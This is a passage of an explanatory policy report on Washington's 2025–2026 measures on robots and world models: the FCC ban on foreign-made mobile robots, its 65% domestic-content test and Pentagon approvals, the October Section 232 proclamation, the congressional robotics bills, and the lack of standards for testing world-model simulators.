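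Zegart draws a more hopeful comparison than Wald. She told Stanford HAI in August that researchers are identifying the problems of world models while the technology is only beginning to leave the laboratory, whereas with language models "we're playing catch-up". But researchers identified many of the problems of language models early too. The Stanford report came out 15 months before ChatGPT, and few rules followed.

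Robots give better reasons to expect a different result with world models. They are easy to notice, and a film of a robot dog needs less explanation than a text generator did in 2021. Their visibility could also mislead lawmakers, because one of the most serious risks of world models is a flawed simulator, which can't be filmed like a robot.

Existing regulators matter more for world models than they did for chatbots. No federal agency was responsible for chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, but many uses of world models will fall under existing rules, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An agency that already regulates surgical robots can ask for better evidence about a simulator without waiting for a new law. But the same model could run in a hospital, a warehouse and a drone, and each regulator would see only part of the problem.

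Rivalry with China also gives both parties a reason to pay attention to robots, much more than it did for chatbots in 2021. But the rivalry is a better reason to fund factories and restrict imports than to test simulators. The October 2022 chip controls are a precedent, because they targeted a Chinese threat but imposed no safety duties on American developers.

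## What has Washington done about robots and world models?

Since 2025 the federal government has paid a lot of attention to foreign robots and very little to world models. Its strongest measure, in July 2026, keeps most new models of foreign humanoids and other mobile robots out of the US market. In October President Trump found that robot imports threaten national security, but he postponed any tariff. Neither action involves testing world models or setting standards for them.

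### What had Washington started before the warning?

The administration was already interested in robots when Wald and Fisher spoke to Politico. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called robotics a next-generation technology essential to national security, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) opened a Section 232 investigation on 2 September 2025 into imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts. Section 232 is the trade law provision that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security. The department has up to 270 days to investigate, and the president then has 90 days to decide, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*.

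Besides robots, the investigation covered computer-controlled machining centres, industrial presses, welding tools, laser cutters and furnaces. The National Association of Manufacturers' notice *New Section 232 Investigation Could Stall Investments in U.S.* estimated that about half a trillion dollars of imports were at stake. The association called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, but said it made the investigation the largest of its kind so far.

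In December 2025 Politico reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics. It doesn't seem to have issued one by the summer of 2026. Sidley's August 2026 briefing sets out the federal policy behind the July ban and mentions an order on national AI policy, but none on robotics.

Besides studying imports, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, most of it for aircraft. That makes it a large customer for autonomous machines, though not for humanoids. Robotics companies wanted something broader. They told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the country needed a national strategy, but it still didn't have one when the warning appeared a month later.

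### What has Congress done since?

In June 2026, members of Congress introduced two robotics bills, the GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) in the House and the National Commission on Robotics Act (S. 4686) in the Senate. Neither appears to have become law. A commission could draft the strategy that the industry wants, but its advice would not be binding. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave Congress a long report in 2021, and few rules on language models followed.

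In July the House voted against military use of Chinese robots. The measure would bind the Pentagon only if the Senate agreed and the president signed it, and it would still leave private buyers free to choose Chinese machines. The administration dealt with those buyers later that month.

### How does the ban on foreign robots work?

The legal basis of the ban is the robot's radio, because devices that connect wirelessly generally need an authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. Communications equipment that the FCC treats as an unacceptable national security risk goes on its Covered List and cannot get a new authorization. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

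The White House effectively made the decision. A panel of officials it had convened sent the FCC a national security finding the day before, and the FCC considers itself obliged to act on such findings. The panel concluded that foreign-built robots could create a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products over national security* (2026). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the aim was to "secure America's critical supply chains", according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). These aims differ, since a robot from a friendly country may pose no cybersecurity risk but still compete with American robots.

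The rule covers many machines besides the humanoids that made headlines. According to Sidley, it applies to a robot that moves on the ground at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. The robot must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second and software that controls it. Robot dogs, warehouse vehicles and delivery robots meet this description, as do heavier household robots, probably including many vacuum cleaners. The officials intended to include consumer products, and cited a security flaw discovered in 2026 that had exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of home robots.

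The rule exempts fixed factory robots, medical devices, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles and most cars. It also exempts drones, which have their own entry on the list. So factories can still buy robot arms from Japan or Germany, and hospitals can still buy foreign surgical robots.

It also applies only to new models. Chinese robots that the FCC authorized before 28 July can stay on sale, but unauthorized ones can't be sold, even if they were already in a warehouse. On the day of the ban, the FCC's engineers waived a rule that would have stopped makers from updating the software of existing robots. The waiver lasts until at least January 2029 and covers updates that protect users, but not changes to hardware. It was sensible because the ban was meant to improve cybersecurity, and thousands of robots would otherwise have gone without security patches.

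The FCC had already used the same method for foreign drones in December 2025 and for home internet routers in March 2026, before the April warning. The finding on robots opens by citing the Action Plan of July 2025. The ban continued this existing policy rather than responding to Wald.

### When does an American robot count as foreign?

The ban depends on where a robot is made, whatever the company's nationality. To count as American, a robot must pass a test from the Buy American Act, a law on federal purchasing. It must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

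This test is demanding for a humanoid. In an invented example that roughly follows McKinsey's estimates of what each part costs, a company assembles a humanoid in Texas from $60,000 of components: $30,000 for actuators, $9,000 for sensors, $8,000 for the computer, $4,500 each for the frame and battery, and $4,000 for everything else.

| Components bought abroad | American share of cost | Result until the end of 2028 | Result from 2029 |
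|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and sensors | 77.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Battery, sensors and frame | 70% | Passes | Fails |
| Battery, sensors and computer | 64% | Fails | Fails |
| Actuators only | 50% | Fails | Fails |

Actuators cost so much that a robot maker that imports all of them fails the test even if everything else is American. Tesla, which reportedly buys Chinese actuators for Optimus, may therefore have to change suppliers or ask for special permission before it can sell a new version. A computer module that Nvidia designed in California may also count as foreign if a factory in Asia made it, because design location does not count under the test.

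Parts from allies don't count as domestic either. The Pentagon's own purchasing rules give credit for components from certain friendly countries, but the ban uses the stricter civilian test. The most realistic way for an American company to avoid Chinese parts is to buy Japanese gears and German screws, but a robot built that way could contain no Chinese components and still fail the test. Companies can still import an actuator or a battery on its own, because the ban doesn't list components separately.

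A company whose robot fails has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, for a Conditional Approval. The application includes a list of parts and where they come from, details of the company's owners, and a plan to move production to the United States. The plan must give figures for new jobs, square feet of factory space and investment. The company then reports on its progress every quarter, and can lose its approval and the right to apply again if it breaks its commitments.

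Sidley calls this industrial policy, and that seems right. The Pentagon can offer a foreign robot maker access to the American market in return for an American factory. But the Pentagon has wide discretion and its decisions are final, so a company can't be sure in advance how big a factory will be enough.

### What did the October proclamation decide?

Trump's proclamation of 28 October 2026 completed the Section 232 investigation but imposed no restrictions. It found that imports of robots and industrial machinery "threaten to impair the national security" (Stan, 2026). Stan's article, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*, reports that Trump told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and to update him within 180 days. If the talks fail, his options include tariffs, quotas, fees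 and a programme to encourage investment in American production.

The decision came late. The 270 days allowed for the investigation ended on 30 May, but the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) dates the department's report to the 90 days before the proclamation, so Lutnick delivered it no earlier than 30 July. The 180 days allowed for talks run until 26 April 2027, nearly 20 months after the investigation began.

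The White House says the country relies on imports for "most types" of robots and industrial machinery. That phrase refers to the number of product types and doesn't show what share of the machines comes from abroad. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026), the proclamation also says that in 2024 American factories shipped about $7.1 trillion of manufactured goods and produced about $86 billion of this equipment. The first figure shows how much of the economy uses such machines, but neither measures dependence on imports. Comparing the $86 billion with the manufacturers' estimate of half a trillion dollars of imports would be misleading, because that estimate includes items such as forklifts and excavators and probably covers a wider range of goods.

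Better figures exist for machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. The United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion worth that it used in 2025, or about half, according to Sun (2026) in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, an issue of a newsletter on the robotics business.

The security argument is partly about weapons, since the military needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks and munitions, and partly about cybersecurity. The proclamation refers to flaws in components from "certain foreign entities" but doesn't name the entities or any country. That leaves room for a deal with China as well as with Japan or Germany.

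Politics probably influenced the timing. The Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in 2026, which made Section 232 more important to him because its legal basis is firmer. But the proclamation came less than a week before the midterm elections, in which voters' main issue was the cost of living, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). It was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after a Section 232 investigation. The first two investigations covered wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

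In April 2026 Trump set a temporary 15% tariff rate on fixed industrial machinery and power equipment under an earlier Section 232 decision on metals, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. Some factory robots may therefore face a tariff, depending on how customs officers classify them, even though the October decision means no new one.

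The ban and the proclamation affect different machines:

| Product | FCC ban of July | Section 232 decision of October |
|---|---|---|
| New model of Chinese humanoid | Blocked unless the Pentagon approves it | Tariff or quota possible after the talks |
| Fixed robot arm from Japan | Exempt | Tariff or quota possible after the talks |
| Chinese actuator sold on its own | Not covered | Tariff or quota possible after the talks |
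| Humanoid assembled in the US with Japanese actuators | Probably blocked unless the Pentagon approves it | Tariff or quota possible on the actuators |
| American-made humanoid running a Chinese world model | Not covered | Not covered |

### How did companies and governments respond?

Brendan Schulman, a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, said the October decision was a strong signal that the government would support a domestic supply chain for robots, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026). Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis said the decision didn't mean immediate tariffs on robots, but thought it made the direction of policy clear. Boston Dynamics, which belongs mostly to Hyundai of South Korea, would gain from less Chinese competition, but it may find the 65% rule awkward because it is developing actuators with a Korean parts maker.

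Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the parts maker Novanta, said the United States makes few industrial robots, although Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan and the American company Teradyne Robotics have announced plans to expand production there. He sees a larger gap in components (sensors, actuators and precision gears) and thinks suppliers will need a lot of help to fill it. The Japanese companies' plans fit the idea that foreign makers will build factories in the country to avoid trade barriers, but the companies may just want to be near a growing market.

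In June, Nvidia presented a humanoid robot design that other companies could copy, which uses a body made by China's Unitree. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told the Associated Press that the ban could affect such partnerships. US developers who want to build on Nvidia's design may now need a different body for any new model.

The ban will probably hurt Chinese companies much less than it limits their American customers' choice of robots. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, said it "will not materially slow" China's development of humanoids, because Chinese makers have a large home market and can export elsewhere. Omdia names Europe as one of their target markets. Li still expected the ban to deprive Chinese makers of an important future market and to protect American developers from price competition.

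The Pentagon had earlier put Unitree on a list of companies that it says have ties to or help the Chinese military. The Chinese government said it "firmly opposes" that claim, and it has also defended its technology more generally as an opportunity for the world. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw the ban as one of several possible sources of conflict before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in September.

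### Do import limits build factories or raise costs?

Supporters of tariffs argue that a protected market gives companies a reason to invest. The Coalition for a Prosperous America (CPA), which lobbies for domestic producers, welcomed the investigation, saying it would give them the certainty they need to expand. The argument has some merit for humanoids, because American makers' small orders keep parts expensive. If customers can no longer choose a cheap Chinese robot, some will buy an American one, and American makers will order more parts.

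Acting early may also be easier. China supplies only a small share of US robotics imports today. But in a comment to the Commerce Department, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a security think tank, said it expected China's position in robotics to grow as its industrial policy takes effect and humanoids become more important (FDD, 2025). Restrictions on Chinese robots would do little harm while American factories hardly use them, but much more once the factories' staff and software depended on them.

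That argument supports restrictions on China, but a tariff on every country would fall mostly on allies such as Japan and Germany. Factories would pay more for robot arms from these allies, which pose little security risk.

NAM (2025) explains in its comments on the investigation that a higher price matters because manufacturers buy a machine only if they expect it to pay for itself through better productivity or quality. They also need to know the costs well ahead. For example, a $100,000 robot arm that saves a factory $40,000 a year pays for itself in two and a half years. With a 25% tariff that the buyer pays in full, it takes more than three. Some factories would still buy it, but others would keep doing the job by hand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Section 232 Robotics and Industrial Machinery Comments* (2025) raised a similar concern about how many kinds of essential equipment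 the investigation covered.

A tariff could slow the growth of the parts industry it was meant to help. A new American factory needs precise grinding machines to make gears for robot joints. Sun found no confirmed American company that builds small-gear grinders, or precision grinders in general, in volume. The factory would have to import its grinders and pay the tariff on them. American machine-tool makers would need to increase their output by 63–83% to replace all imports, even if demand stayed the same. Exempting machines that nobody makes in the United States would avoid much of this problem, and the talks give officials time to draw up the exemptions.

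CPA and NAM disagree about tariffs, but both say that companies need certainty before they invest. Because of the delay, a company that wants to build a gear factory won't know until at least April 2027 whether the government will protect its product, tax its equipment, or do both.

The FCC's ban will mainly affect warehouses, households and laboratories. It is less of a problem for ordinary factories because fixed robots are exempt. Most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*. A university that wants a cheap Unitree robot can still buy a model that the FCC has already authorized, but not its successor. As the older models disappear, researchers may have to pay more for each robot and so record less of the action-labelled data that world models need, even though the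 policy began with an AI plan. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

The evidence doesn't yet show which side is right. The ban was four months old in early December 2026, and a factory takes longer than that to build. Production under the Pentagon's approvals would be a good test, especially if the Pentagon published the figures on jobs, floor space and investment that the companies have to report every quarter.

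### Which measures deal with world models themselves?

Most of the federal measures restrict imports or could do so later. Fewer build capacity, and it is hard to find one that addresses world models as software that needs data, testing or standards.

| Measure | Restricts imports | Builds capacity | Addresses world models as software |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ban | Yes | Indirectly, through the 65% rule and investment pledges | Barely; applicants for approval must say where the software comes from |
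| Section 232 proclamation | Not yet | Possibly, if it leads to an investment programme | No |
| House vote on Chinese robots | No, but would limit military use | No | No |
| National Commission on Robotics Act | No | Only through advice | Possibly, if the commission takes up the subject |
| Pentagon spending on autonomous systems | No | Yes, as a customer | Possibly, where it pays for control software |

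The wording of the FCC's rule comes closest to covering world models. Its definition of a robot includes the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training, whether they run on the robot or on a distant computer. But as Sidley points out, whether the ban applies depends only on where the hardware comes from. The rule therefore treats a Japanese robot controlled by an American world model as foreign, but not an American robot controlled by a Chinese world model, even though the Chinese software could just as easily send pictures of a customer's home to someone abroad.

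The government may deal with this separately. In July it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-source AI models, according to ABC News. A strict rule might also cover Nvidia's Cosmos 3, one of the leading American world models, because Nvidia built it partly on models from Alibaba. A narrower rule would have to specify how much Chinese material a model can contain, which is harder to calculate than the cost of an actuator.

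Research funding and standards would help most directly, and the government already has agencies for both. The National Science Foundation runs a pilot version of the National AI Research Resource, but in August Wald was still asking for it to cover shared robot data. NIST has long developed physical test courses for robots, including those that search collapsed buildings. A test course can show whether a robot climbs a particular set of stairs, but not whether the simulator that trained it is accurate enough for all the stairs it will meet later.

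The Pentagon's testing manual has a similar gap. The Pentagon now also decides which foreign robots can enter the American market, and its application form covers parts, owners, jobs and floor space. A robot that learned to walk in a simulator with the wrong friction for a wet floor could still meet all of those requirements.
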